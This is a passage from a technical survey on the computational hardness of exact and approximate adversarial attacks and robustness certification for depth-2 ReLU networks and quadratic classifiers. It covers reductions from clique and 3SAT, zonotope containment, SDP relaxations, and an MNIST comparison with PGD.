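Its height is 1, and it is 0 once |t| ≥ w. The network adds up two kinds of spike:

- for each vertex v of colour c, a node spike of half-width 1/8 in x_c, centred at ωᵥ
- for each edge between u and v, of colours r and c, an edge spike of half-width 1/4 in the sum x_r + x_c, centred at ωᵤ + ωᵥ.

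With |V| vertices and |E| edges, this takes 3(|V| + |E|) hidden units. An edge spike depends only on a sum, so different edges need different sums. If two red vertices had labels 1 and 2 and two green vertices had labels 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would also create a spike at (2, 3), because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, whether or not vertices 2 and 3 are joined. Froese and colleagues therefore take the labels from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. The greedy construction, which always adds the smallest number that creates no repeated sum, starts 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. Its mth member is at most of order m³, so the labels stay small.

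Let f be the sum of all the spikes and let T = k + C(k, 2), the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours. We claim that the maximum of f is T if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and at most T − 1 otherwise.

For the easy direction, if there is a clique, we can set the input for each colour to the label of the clique's vertex of that colour. Every colour then contributes a node spike of height 1, and every pair of colours contributes an edge spike of height 1.

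For the other direction, suppose f(x) > T − 1. Spikes belonging to the same colour or the same pair of colours do not overlap, so f is a sum of T terms between 0 and 1, and none of them can be 0. Each x_c is therefore within 1/8 of the label of some vertex of colour c, and that vertex is unique. For any two colours, the sum of the two inputs is then within 1/4 of the sum of the chosen labels. It is also within 1/4 of the label sum of some edge between these colours, because the edge term is positive. Two whole numbers less than 1/2 apart are equal, and in a Sidon set equal sums come from the same pair. So the chosen vertices are joined, and since this holds for every pair of colours, they form a clique. ∎

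### A graph with three colours

As an example, consider a graph with two red vertices labelled 1 and 2, a green vertex labelled 4 and a blue vertex labelled 8. Its edges are 1–4, 4–8 and 2–8, with label sums 5, 12 and 10. Here k = 3 and T = 6. The network has three inputs and 21 hidden units.

At the point (1, 4, 8), all three node spikes and the edge spikes at 5 and 12 contribute to f. The red and blue inputs sum to 9, where there is no spike, so f = 5. At (2, 4, 8), the three node spikes and the edge spikes at 10 and 12 contribute, but there is no spike at 6, so again f = 5. No point gives a larger value, because the graph has no triangle. Adding the edge 1–8 puts a spike at 9, which raises f to 6 at (1, 4, 8).

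This becomes a question about adversarial examples if the score is T − 1/2 − f(x) and the attacked input is x* = 0, with a budget equal to the largest label. In the example, the score at 0 is 5.5. Without the extra edge, the score never falls below 0.5, so the network is robust at every distance. With the edge, the score reaches −0.5 at (1, 4, 8), and the robust radius is just below 8.

### What this implies for running times

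An algorithm that found attacks in ρ(d)·Nᶜ time would thus find cliques in comparable time. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), under which 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, implies a sharper bound. Under ETH, no algorithm solves Multicolored Clique in ρ(k)·N^o(k) time for any function ρ, where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k. Since the network has k inputs and polynomial size, no algorithm can compute exact attacks or certificates in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time either. This rules out a running time such as N^√d and makes enumeration optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

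That constant could still matter. A dense graph has on the order of |V|² edges, so cell enumeration on its network can take about |V|²ᵏ steps, while trying every choice of one vertex per colour takes at most |V|ᵏ. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm for networks can run in time n^(cd) with c below 1.

The problem stays hard even with small weights and sparse connections, since every hidden unit in the construction depends on only one or two inputs and has whole-number weights and bias of moderate size. The spikes need units of both signs, but with a Euclidean budget the problem is hard even when all units have positive sign. Checking the 2ᵈ corners of the cube is no longer an option, because the Euclidean ball has no corners. If such a network has no biases and is attacked at 0, the largest gain is δ times the length of the longest vector in the zonotope Z⁺. Dewasurendra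 and Jayawardhana, Cao and colleagues, and Das and colleagues independently proved in 2026 that finding this length is W[1]-hard with respect to d.

### Removing the biases

The reduction uses biases to position the spikes. To prove hardness for networks without biases, and so for zonotopes, Froese and colleagues use the extra input τ from the zonotope argument, multiplying each hidden bias by τ and the output constant by |τ|. They call this homogenization.

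Start from g(x) = f(x) − (T − 1), whose maximum is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise. A node spike centred at ω becomes

(max(0, t + wτ) − 2·max(0, t) + max(0, t − wτ))/w, with t = x_c − ωτ.

For τ > 0 this is the old spike, stretched by the factor τ in width and height and moved to ωτ. Replacing τ with −τ while keeping t fixed only exchanges the first and last terms. Since spikes are symmetric, the new network h satisfies

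h(x, τ) = |τ|·g(x/τ) for every τ ≠ 0.

At τ = 0 the three terms cancel, so h = 0. Therefore h is positive somewhere exactly when g is, and the construction adds only one input. For a spike at ω = 1, for example, the graph of h is a pair of ridges along the line x = τ, whose height |τ| falls to zero at the origin.

As in the networks built from positive cuts, the origin now has adversarial examples either at every distance or at none, so exact search is also W[1]-hard for arbitrarily small budgets.

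### The same reduction in zonotopes

A network without biases attains a positive value exactly when the zonotope of its helping units is not contained in the zonotope of its opposing units. In the coordinates (x_c, τ), a node spike at ω has the helping vectors (8, 1 − 8ω) and (8, −1 − 8ω) and the opposing vector (16, −16ω). The two helping segments span a parallelogram with the opposing segment as its diagonal. The other two corners lie 1 above and 1 below the diagonal's midpoint in the τ direction. The height is also 1 for edge spikes.

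Once all the spikes are added up, the farthest the helping zonotope sticks out in the τ direction is the maximum of f. The output constant extends the opposing zonotope by T − 1 both upwards and downwards. This covers the helping zonotope unless the graph has a clique, in which case T parallelograms stick out together.

Deciding that one zonotope is not contained in another is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension d, and under the ETH no algorithm decides containment in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time. A zonotope generated by n segments has O(n^(d−1)) corners, so testing each corner with a linear program is also essentially optimal.

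### Injectivity is easier

Some hard questions about a hidden layer behave differently. A layer is injective if no two inputs produce the same outputs in all its units. Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, but they also gave an algorithm that takes (d + 1)ᵈ times polynomial time, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

One can assume that the biases are zero. The layer then fails to be injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active units in some cell do not span the whole space, because the input can move in a direction that no active unit detects. The algorithm looks for such a cell by fixing active units one at a time:

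1. If the weight vectors of the units fixed so far span the space, give up on this branch.
2. Otherwise, consider the units whose weight vectors lie outside their span. Use a linear program to look for a point where the fixed units are active and all of these are inactive. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
3. If there is no such point, at least one of these units is active at every point that remains. By Helly's theorem, a classical result on convex sets, some d + 1 of them already suffice for this. Branch on which of the d + 1 to fix next.

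Each branching raises the dimension of the span by one, so it can happen at most d times. For d = 3 the search has on the order of 64 branches, however many units the layer has. The search for an attack has no comparable measure of progress, because the value of g is a sum over all the units and fixing d of them gives little information about the rest.

With two hidden layers, injectivity loses this advantage. Given a depth-2 network f, Froese and colleagues build a network that maps (x, t) to x together with

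t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, this expression increases with t. If f(x) > 0, it decreases as t goes from 0 to f(x), so t = −f(x) and t = f(x) give the same value. The new network is injective exactly when f is never positive, and deciding whether it is non-injective is W[1]-hard.

### More hidden layers

In a deeper network, each additional hidden layer subdivides the cells formed by the layers before it. For a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer (so ℓ = 2 for a depth-2 network), enumeration takes n^((ℓ−1)d) time, up to a polynomial factor. Deciding whether the network attains a positive value is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, so the level of hardness also rises with depth.

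The classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on form a hierarchy. They ask whether a logical circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k true variables. For W[t], the circuits have bounded depth, and no path from an input to the output passes through more than t gates with three or more incoming wires. To encode such a question, the k inputs of the network name the true variables, and spikes in the first hidden layer decode them. Later layers then evaluate the gates. For m values s₁, …, sₘ between 0 and 1, the network can use

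- min(1, s₁ + … + sₘ) for "or"
- max(0, s₁ + … + sₘ − m + 1) for "and".

Each extra hidden layer can evaluate one more level of large gates, though the construction needs some adjustments when the number of hidden layers is odd. The depth-2 case was harder to prove because it has no second hidden layer to combine the spikes, so the proof uses the Sidon set to make up for that.

For depth-2 networks, the exact level in the W-hierarchy is unknown. The problem lies in W[P], which contains every W[t], because a short list of hyperplanes is enough to identify a cell by d + 1 of its corners, each the intersection of d hyperplanes. With three inputs and 1,024 units, this list takes about 130 bits, compared with 1,024 for a full activation pattern. Nobody has shown that the problem belongs to any W[t], or that it is W[2]-hard.

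### One input and four units per layer

Depth alone is enough to make verification hard. A depth-2 network with a single input is easy to verify, since n units have at most n breakpoints and the extreme values are at breakpoints or at the ends of the allowed interval. Froese and colleagues show that verification with one input is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete even when every hidden layer has four units and the input lies between 0 and 1.

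Their reduction from 3SAT stores an assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, writing 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work, because reading the first one requires a jump at 1/2 and a ReLU network is continuous. In base 4, the number lies in [1/4, 1/2) if its first digit is 1 and in [3/4, 1) if it is 3, so a continuous function can read the digit by rising from 1 to 3 in the gap.

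After reading a digit, the network moves it to the end of the number, so reading every digit once restores the original number. The network reads all the digits once per clause and records the results in a second number, p. At the start of each clause, it replaces p with 3/4 + p/4, and it subtracts 3/4 at the first true literal. At the end, the base-4 digits of p are 0 for satisfied clauses and 3 for violated ones, so p = 0 means that the assignment satisfies the formula. For the clauses "y₁ or not y₂" and "not y₁ or y₂", the input 7/16, which stands for "true, false", gives p = 3/4 because the second clause fails. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", gives p = 0.

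Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, and the network has to reject them. Bournez and colleagues use the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 on [1/4, 1/2), 4x − 3 on [3/4, 1], and 1 elsewhere.

The function F strips off a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends every other number to 1, which is a fixed point. Applied v times, F returns 0 exactly at the 2ᵛ numbers that encode assignments to v variables. The network is continuous, so it replaces the jumps in F with steep slopes of width ε. These slopes create a few false zeros next to codes with fewer than v digits, and another stage fills in the missing digits so that these inputs also encode assignments. The final output is 0 somewhere if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not. With 1/4 subtracted from the output, an attack on x* = 1/2 with budget 1/2 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

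This hardness result depends on exact arithmetic much more than the clique reduction does. For ten clauses in five variables, ε is about 10⁻¹³⁴, far below the rounding error of ordinary floating-point numbers near 1/4. The clique network needs only moderately sized whole numbers.

With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the network's output is monotone and L hidden layers produce at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. With three units per layer, the problem is NP-complete if the input must be a valid code. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity is open for two and three units per layer.

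## Approximation: where networks and polynomials part

Exact attacks and certificates are intractable in general for both quadratic classifiers and depth-2 networks, but the two classes differ in how well efficient algorithms can approximate them. For every quadratic, an efficient algorithm achieves a radius factor of O(√log n). For depth-2 networks with units of both signs, no efficient algorithm achieves any radius factor unless P = NP, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

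### No factor for the maximum

An algorithm approximates a maximum within a factor α if it returns a number between 1/α times the maximum and the maximum when the maximum is positive, and returns no positive number otherwise. In 2025 Froese and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm does this for ReLU networks with any constant α. In 2026 Froese and colleagues extended the result to every factor and to networks with few inputs. Approximating the maximum of a depth-2 network over a polyhedron within any factor is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d, and under the exponential time hypothesis no algorithm does it in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time. This holds even when the polyhedron is a cube.

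The proof uses the sum of spikes that encodes a clique problem with k colours. The maximum of this sum is T = k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and at most T − 1 otherwise. Subtracting T − 1 from the output makes the maximum 1 in the first case and at most 0 in the second. An approximation of this new maximum within any factor is positive only in the first case, so it decides whether the clique exists.

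The argument here depends on the subtraction. Without it, approximation is easy, because setting each input to the label of any vertex of its colour gives a value of k from the node spikes alone, which is at least 2/(k + 1) of the maximum. With ten colours, that is within a factor of 5.5 of the maximum. But a classifier can have any output constant, and an attacker has to push the score past zero whatever that constant is.

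For quadratics, one can avoid the problem by approximating the gain, the amount by which an attack raises g above its starting value. The gain does not depend on the output constant and can be written as q(z) = zᵀAz + b·z. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues finds a point ẑ within γδ whose gain is at least the maximum over the cube of radius δ. If b·ẑ is negative, replacing ẑ with −ẑ makes it positive and leaves the quadratic part unchanged. Dividing the point by γ then brings it back into the cube. This divides the quadratic part by γ² and the linear part only by γ, so the result keeps at least 1/γ² of the gain. The gain of any quadratic can therefore be approximated within a factor of γ² = O(log n).

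This does not work for networks. Subtracting T − 1 from the clique network and removing its biases gives a network h that is 0 at the origin. Its gain from the origin therefore equals its value, and deciding whether its maximum is positive or zero is as hard as before.

### Additive error

An additive guarantee, which allows the algorithm to miss the maximum by a fixed amount, does not depend on the output constant either. It does depend on the scale of the weights, which is fixed in the maximum cut networks because every output weight has size 1. A network of this kind with k hidden units corresponds to a graph with k/2 edges. With a budget of 1, the attacker maximizes the sum of |zᵢ − zⱼ| over the edges, and the maximum is twice the maximum cut. Every graph has a cut that contains at least half its edges, so the maximum lies between k/2 and k.

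Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a point within εk of the maximum. Cutting the graph at the best threshold turns this point into a cut with at most εk/2 fewer edges than the maximum cut. Since the maximum cut has at least k/4 edges, the cut loses at most a fraction 2ε of them. By Håstad's theorem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fractional loss below 1/17 unless P = NP, so under P ≠ NP, ε must be at least 1/34.

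For 1,024 hidden units, this rules out a guaranteed error below about 30, where the maximum is between 512 and 1,024. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm guarantees an error of at most 12.2 percent of k on these networks, so the best possible guarantee is between about 3 and 12 percent of k.

Every unit in these networks helps the attack, and the robust radius can still be approximated within a factor of about 1.14. Additive hardness alone therefore does not rule out a useful approximation of the radius.

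### No factor for the robust radius

In 2018, Weng and colleagues proved the first hardness result for approximating the radius itself. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ1 robust radius of a ReLU network with n hidden units within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n. Their proof reduces from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given list that together contain all n elements.

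Their warm-up proof restricts the inputs to 0 and 1. Input uⱼ is 1 if one chooses set j, and each element i has a hidden unit

max(0, 1 − the sum of uⱼ over the sets j that contain i),

which is 1 if no chosen set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The class changes when all these units are 0, and the ℓ1 distance from the starting point 0 is the number of chosen sets.

With real inputs, this layer would be easy to attack, because every unit opposes the attack and a linear program allows solutions that take half of one set and half of another. The full proof adds hidden units to rule out these fractional covers, and it needs more than one hidden layer.

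For depth-2 networks a much stronger statement holds. Froese and colleagues prove their theorem for the maximum and do not state it for the robust radius, but the second follows from the first in a few lines. Take the bias-free clique network h, and let R be the largest vertex label. If the graph has the required clique, then h(x, 1) = 1 for the point x that lists the clique's labels. If not, h is never positive. Now define the classifier

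f = δ/(2R) − h

and attack it at the origin, where h is 0 and the class is +1.

If there is a clique, shrink the point (x, 1) by the factor δ/R. All its coordinates are then at most δ. Since h has no biases, its value shrinks by the same factor, to δ/R, and the score is

δ/(2R) − δ/R = −δ/(2R).

So there is an adversarial example within δ. If there is no clique, the score is at least δ/(2R) everywhere, and there is no adversarial example at any distance. ∎

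In the first case an algorithm for the relaxed task cannot certify robustness, and in the second it has no attack to return, so its answer determines whether the clique exists, whatever γ is. The same holds in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 if R is replaced with (k + 1)R, because the point (x, 1) has k + 1 coordinates of size at most R and therefore norm at most (k + 1)R.

The networks built from positive cuts already had either a small or an infinite robust radius, but they need one input per vertex. The clique network has only k + 1 inputs, so the hardness carries over to low dimension. Enumerating the cells takes about nᵈ steps, and the exponent d can't be replaced with anything that grows more slowly, even if the radius is allowed to be wrong by a factor of a million.

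The attack on f starts at a point where every hidden unit is exactly at its threshold. If all the units helped the attack, Grothendieck's inequality would give a radius factor of 1.782. The best possible factor is infinite instead of constant only because some units oppose the attack.

### Does a larger margin help?

The starting score δ/(2R) is tiny. For a graph with 100 vertices, R can be on the order of a million, and with δ = 0.3 the score is about 0.00000015. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about that far apart, so single-precision arithmetic could not reliably compute the class. A user might reasonably distrust a classifier whose score is this close to zero, regardless of the verifier's result.

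Scaling the weights changes the score without changing the problem, so the margin should be judged relative to the size of the weights. Within the budget, the score can change by at most δ times the sum of |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖₁ over all units. If the starting score exceeds this bound, this alone proves that the network is robust. In the clique network with 100 vertices, the starting score is less than a billionth of the bound.

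But requiring a larger share does not restore a guarantee. The 3SAT network from Soltanalian's proof about noise has a large margin, and a small addition to it makes the problem hard for every radius factor. Over the cube of radius 1/2 around (1/2, …, 1/2), the network's output g has a maximum of m/3 if the formula, with m clauses, is satisfiable, and at most 3m/10 if it is one of the unsatisfiable formulas in Håstad's theorem.

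Since g could be larger outside the cube, we add two units for each variable xᵢ, max(0, xᵢ − 1) and max(0, −xᵢ), each with output weight −oᵢ, where oᵢ is the number of clauses that contain xᵢ. Moving xᵢ a distance s beyond the interval from 0 to 1 raises the original part of g by at most (2/3)·oᵢ·s, while one of the new units lowers g by oᵢ·s, so leaving the cube never increases g.

Let the score be 19m/60 − g, and let the attack start at the center of the cube. Each clause contributes −1/6 to g there, so the starting score is 29m/60. If the formula is satisfiable, some corner of the cube, at distance 1/2, has score −m/60. In the other case, the score is at least m/60 at every distance. The starting score is about 11 percent of 4.5m, the bound on the change in score, and the relaxed task is still NP-hard for every γ.

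Whatever makes trained networks easier to attack or certify must therefore involve how the score behaves away from x*, not just a confident score at x*.

### Why quadratics escape

If the perturbation can be any size, the attacker must decide whether g is positive anywhere. A homogeneous quadratic zᵀAz is positive somewhere exactly when A has a positive eigenvalue, which is easy to check. The same problem is NP-hard for networks without biases and for homogeneous quartics.

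Approximating the robust radius within any factor, however large, requires answering this question for classifiers like f above, because their robust radius can be infinite. In this respect a depth-2 network is like a degree-4 polynomial, even though each of its pieces is linear. Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is easy to find a point where a bias-free depth-2 network is nonzero, but the network's value there may have the wrong sign.

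When all units help the attack, a factor of γ = n is always achievable, even if many units are active at x*, because g is convex. The method evaluates g at the 2n points that change a single coordinate by nδ or −nδ, and returns the best one. The convex hull of these points contains the cube of radius δ, and a convex function on the hull is largest at one of the 2n points, so the returned point does at least as well as the best point in the cube. In the triangle network with δ = 0.3, the method returns (0.9, 0, 0), whose score is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. With 784 pixels the guarantee is useless in practice, but no comparable one exists once opposing units are present.

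The table collects the radius factors. Networks "at threshold" are those in which every hidden unit's weighted sum plus bias is zero at x*.

| Classifier | Norm | Factor achieved in polynomial time | Factor ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTF of degree 1 | ℓ∞ | 1 | none |
| PTF of degree 2 | ℓ∞ | O(√log n) | below (log n)^(1/2 − o(1)) by Minzer and Zheng's result, unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms |
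| PTF of degree 2 | ℓ2 | 1 | none |
| PTF of degree 4 or more | any | none | all |
| Network, opposing units only | ℓ∞ | 1 | none |
| Network, helping units only, at threshold | ℓ∞ | about 1.782 | below 17/16 |
| Network, helping units only, at threshold | ℓ2 | about 1.25 | exactly 1 |
| Network, helping units only, any x* | ℓ∞ | n | below 17/16 |
| Network, both kinds of unit | any ℓp, p ≥ 1 | none | all |

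The last column assumes P ≠ NP unless the table names another assumption. Minzer and Zheng's hardness result for Quadratic Programming dates from 2024, so in 2019 Awasthi and colleagues could cite only a hardness factor of (log n)ᶜ for some constant c > 0.

### Conditions that could restore a guarantee

In 2019, Awasthi and colleagues proved a guarantee for their attack on depth-2 networks, but only under conditions on the solution of the semidefinite program. They called this unsatisfactory and asked for an explicit structural property of the network and the input instead. The later hardness results explain why they needed some condition but do not identify which condition.

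Soltanalian names monotonicity as a possible basis for fast algorithms, and this property is easy to exploit. Suppose that for each input coordinate j, the products aᵢwᵢⱼ have the same sign for all units i, apart from zeros. Then the score only rises or only falls as that coordinate increases. The best attack moves every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction, just as for a linear classifier, so γ = 1. Such a network may contain both helping and opposing units. The triangle network is not monotone, because it contains both z₁ − z₂ and z₂ − z₁.

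Another possibility is to require that the helping units dominate. Take a network without hidden biases, attacked at 0, with helping vectors pᵢ and opposing vectors qⱼ. Suppose one can write every opposing vector as

qⱼ = Σᵢ λⱼᵢpᵢ with all λⱼᵢ ≥ 0,

using each pᵢ with a total weight Σⱼ λⱼᵢ of at most β < 1. A linear program can find the smallest such β. Since max(0, s + t) ≤ max(0, s) + max(0, t), it follows that O(z) ≤ β·H(z) for every z.

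The attacker can now ignore the opposing units and maximize H alone. Alon and Naor's algorithm finds a point where H is 56.1 percent of its maximum over the cube. The opposing units cancel at most a fraction β of this value, and scaling the point up by 1.782/(1 − β) makes up for both the approximation and the cancellation. With β = 1/2, the radius factor is about 3.6.

This is an explicit property of the network that a computer can check quickly, but it is very restrictive. It implies that no perturbation moves the score further into the correct class, so x* must be the point where the network is most confident, which is rarely true of ordinary inputs.

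If a bias-free network has only r opposing units, one can decide in polynomial time, for fixed r, whether its robust radius is finite. If some helping vector lies outside the span of the opposing vectors, some direction activates that helping unit and leaves all the opposing units at zero, so g is positive there. Otherwise both zonotopes lie in a space of at most r dimensions, and one can test the corners of the helping units' zonotope in polynomial time. This test does not determine how large the radius is.

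When the input dimension d is fixed, exact answers take polynomial time, and approximation improves on this only if the units all have the same sign. For networks at threshold with only helping units, the task is to maximize a sum of absolute values Σᵢ |pᵢ·z|. Froese and colleagues (2026) use a theorem of Cohen and Peng to replace this sum, whatever its length, with one of order (d log d)/ε² terms that matches it within a factor of 1 + ε for every z. Finding the exact maximum under a Euclidean budget is W[1]-hard, but one can approximate it by enumerating the corners of the shorter sum's zonotope. The exponential part of the running time then depends only on d and ε, not on the number of hidden units.

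Compressing the helping and opposing units separately does not work, because small relative errors in two large sums can exceed the difference between them. For example, adding the edge 2–4 to the earlier three-colour graph with vertices labelled 1, 2, 4 and 8 makes 2, 4 and 8 a clique. At the corresponding point of the bias-free network, the helping units sum to 30 and the opposing units to 29, so a 5 percent error in either sum is enough to hide the attack. In larger graphs, both sums can grow with the labels while the difference stays at 1.

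## Semidefinite relaxations for one hidden layer

A semidefinite program (SDP) gives a valid upper bound on M(δ) for every depth-2 network that has both helping and opposing units. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a radius factor for all of these networks, so the SDP bound must be loose on some of them. With one hidden layer, a short formula shows where the looseness comes from.

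### From numbers to vectors

Awasthi and colleagues adapted their SDP for quadratics to networks. As before, each coordinate zⱼ of the perturbation becomes a vector uⱼ of length at most δ, and a unit vector u₀ marks the positive direction. The number tᵢ(z) = tᵢ(0) + wᵢ·z that hidden unit i compares with zero becomes the vector

Tᵢ = tᵢ(0)·u₀ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ.

The output of a helping unit is (t + |t|)/2, and |t| is the largest value of σt for σ between −1 and 1. The SDP replaces each σ with a vector vᵢ of length at most 1, so σt becomes ⟨vᵢ, Tᵢ⟩. Opposing units need no extra vector. As in the linear program for opposing units alone, a variable rᵢ takes the place of the unit's output, and the maximization pushes it down as far as the constraints allow. The whole program is

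maximize −yc + Σ_helping ½|aᵢ|(⟨vᵢ, Tᵢ⟩ + ⟨Tᵢ, u₀⟩) − Σ_opposing |aᵢ|rᵢ

subject to ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ δ, ‖u₀‖ = 1, ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ 1, rᵢ ≥ 0 and rᵢ ≥ ⟨Tᵢ, u₀⟩.

Call its optimum S(δ). As for quadratics, S(δ) ≥ M(δ), so a negative S(δ) certifies robustness within δ.

We can solve for vᵢ and rᵢ by hand. The best vᵢ points along Tᵢ, which makes ⟨vᵢ, Tᵢ⟩ the length of Tᵢ, and the best rᵢ is the larger of its two lower bounds. Therefore S(δ) is the maximum, over the vectors uⱼ alone, of

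−yc + Σ_helping ½|aᵢ|(‖Tᵢ‖ + ⟨Tᵢ, u₀⟩) − Σ_opposing |aᵢ|·max(0, ⟨Tᵢ, u₀⟩).

If every uⱼ is a multiple of u₀, this is g(z). Otherwise some Tᵢ may have a part perpendicular to u₀. That part increases ‖Tᵢ‖ and therefore the contribution of a helping unit, but it does not increase the amount an opposing unit subtracts. All the looseness comes from this difference, so S(δ) = M(δ) when there are no helping units.

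A small network shows how bad it can get. Take

f(z) = 1 − |z₁| − |z₂| + |z₁ + z₂| + |z₁ − z₂|

at x* = 0. The last two terms add up to twice the larger of |z₁| and |z₂|, so the score never falls below 1 and the network is robust at every distance. In the SDP, u₁ and u₂ can both be perpendicular to u₀. The opposing units then contribute 0, the two helping terms contribute δ each, and S(δ) = 2δ − 1. The SDP certifies only budgets below 1/2. Something similar can happen at any input where all units are at their thresholds, because perpendicular vectors make every opposing term vanish.

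### Rounding in opposite directions

If S(δ) is not negative, the algorithm looks for an attack. It draws a random Gaussian vector ζ, as for quadratics, but scales the perturbation and the sign variables differently:

ẑⱼ = ⟨uⱼ, u₀⟩ + (1/ε)·⟨uⱼ⊥, ζ⟩ and σ̂ᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, u₀⟩ + ε·⟨vᵢ⊥, ζ⟩,

where ⊥ denotes the part perpendicular to u₀. With h helping units, ε is of order 1/√log h.

The reason is that only the perturbation may leave its range. A σ̂ᵢ outside the interval from −1 to 1 would give its unit more than |t|, which no input can do. The largest of h Gaussians is typically of order √log h, so multiplying by ε keeps the random parts of the σ̂ᵢ bounded. Dividing by ε in ẑⱼ cancels this factor in the product, so the average of σ̂ᵢẑⱼ is exactly ⟨vᵢ, uⱼ⟩ and the helping terms keep their SDP value on average. The division also enlarges the perturbation, to order δ·√(log n · log h).

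The triangle network is robust at a budget of 0.3, but its SDP value is 3√3 × 0.3 − 3/2 ≈ 0.06, so the algorithm proceeds to rounding. The optimal u₁, u₂ and u₃ have length 0.3 and lie at 120° to each other in a plane perpendicular to u₀. With ε = 1/2, one possible draw gives ẑ = (0, −0.52, 0.52). The score there is 1.5 − 2.08 = −0.58, so ẑ is an adversarial example at 1.73 times the budget, which the relaxed task allows. To test ẑ, one runs the network on it; the σ̂ᵢ are used only in the proof.

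### Why the guarantee depends on the SDP solution

The rounding can go wrong in two ways, the first of which concerns the helping units. Suppose ⟨vᵢ, u₀⟩ = μ > 0. The perpendicular part of vᵢ then has length at most √(1 − μ²). If it has this length, σ̂ᵢ stays below 1 only if ε times the Gaussian factor is at most √((1 − μ)/(1 + μ)), which is about 0.07 for μ = 0.99. Values of μ close to 1 are therefore a problem, although μ = 1 is harmless because nothing random remains.

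The second concerns the opposing units, which subtracted nothing for the perpendicular parts in the SDP but do react to ẑ. Since max(0, p + q) ≤ max(0, p) + max(0, q), the average loss is at most

(0.4/ε)·Σ_opposing |aᵢ|·‖Tᵢ⊥‖.

If this loss is smaller than S(δ) and the σ̂ᵢ stay in range, the average of g(ẑ) is positive, so an attack exists. In the network with four absolute values, the loss is about 2.26δ/ε while S(δ) is 2δ − 1, so the argument fails, as it must.

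Both conditions involve the vectors uⱼ and vᵢ, so whether they hold can depend on the input and the budget as well as the weights. Awasthi and colleagues mention "regularity conditions" on the solution without stating them. A reviewer of their NeurIPS submission described a guarantee with an additional constraint on the last layer or on the SDP solution. Under that guarantee, for a margin m, the algorithm either found an attack within roughly √(log n)·δ/m or ruled out attacks within δ that pushed the score past zero by more than m. The reviewer could not judge how reasonable the assumptions were. In *Learning under Adversarial Resilience* (2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Dutta calls the condition natural and reports that it held in practice. That is encouraging for the networks in the experiments, but it doesn't show which other networks the attack is reliable on.

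### The attack on handwritten digits

Awasthi and colleagues tested the attack in 2019 on a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, trained on the MNIST digits. Each SDP had 1,809 vectors and took about 200 seconds to solve on a desktop computer. They compared the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises g and then clips it back into the cube.

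| Budget δ | Test images | SDP attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 random images on which PGD succeeded | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 random images on which PGD failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | all 138 images on which PGD succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 selected images on which PGD failed | 45 |

The 244 successes are the most interesting result, because they mean that PGD missed an adversarial example on at least 30 percent of the images it seemed unable to attack. The network was trained against PGD at this budget, though, so it may resist PGD better than other attacks. The 45 successes in the last row are weaker evidence about typical images, since the 100 images had the smallest gap between the two highest outputs, where an attack should be easiest.

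The experiment departed from the theory by running the SDP with a smaller budget, 0.07δ in the first case and 0.2δ in the second, to keep the rounded perturbations within δ. At δ = 0.3 the vectors therefore had length at most 0.021, and a negative SDP value would have certified only that radius. The results measure the attack's success and do not show how many images the SDP can certify at 0.3. The attack tried only the class with the second-highest output for each image, so trying all classes could only have found more adversarial examples.

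A second reviewer asked for a comparison with exact verifiers, which are also slower than PGD and usually find more adversarial examples. The published experiments do not include that comparison.

### One bound for every input

Two papers from 2018 used SDPs to certify robustness rather than to find attacks. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang bounded how fast the network's score can change with the input and used the same bound for every input.

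Moving from x* to x* + z changes the score by the average gradient along the line between them, times z. This change is at most δ times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries. The gradient of a depth-2 network is Σᵢ aᵢsᵢwᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. Raghunathan and colleagues let the sᵢ take any values between 0 and 1, even values that no input produces, and bound the resulting quadratic problem with an SDP. If L is the optimal value of the SDP, the certified radius at x* is |f(x*)|/L. One SDP for each pair of classes is enough for the whole dataset.

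For the triangle network, L = 3√3, which certifies a radius of 0.289 at x* = 0, the same as the SDP of Awasthi and colleagues. At (1, 0, −1), where the score is −5/2 and every unit opposes the attack, L certifies 0.48, while their SDP gives the exact radius of 5/8. Awasthi and colleagues call their SDP strictly stronger, and the formula for S(δ) shows that it is never weaker. By the triangle inequality, ‖Tᵢ‖ is at most |tᵢ(0)| plus the length of Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ. If we apply this to each helping unit and a similar inequality to each opposing one, we find that S(δ) is at most −|f(x*)| + δL.

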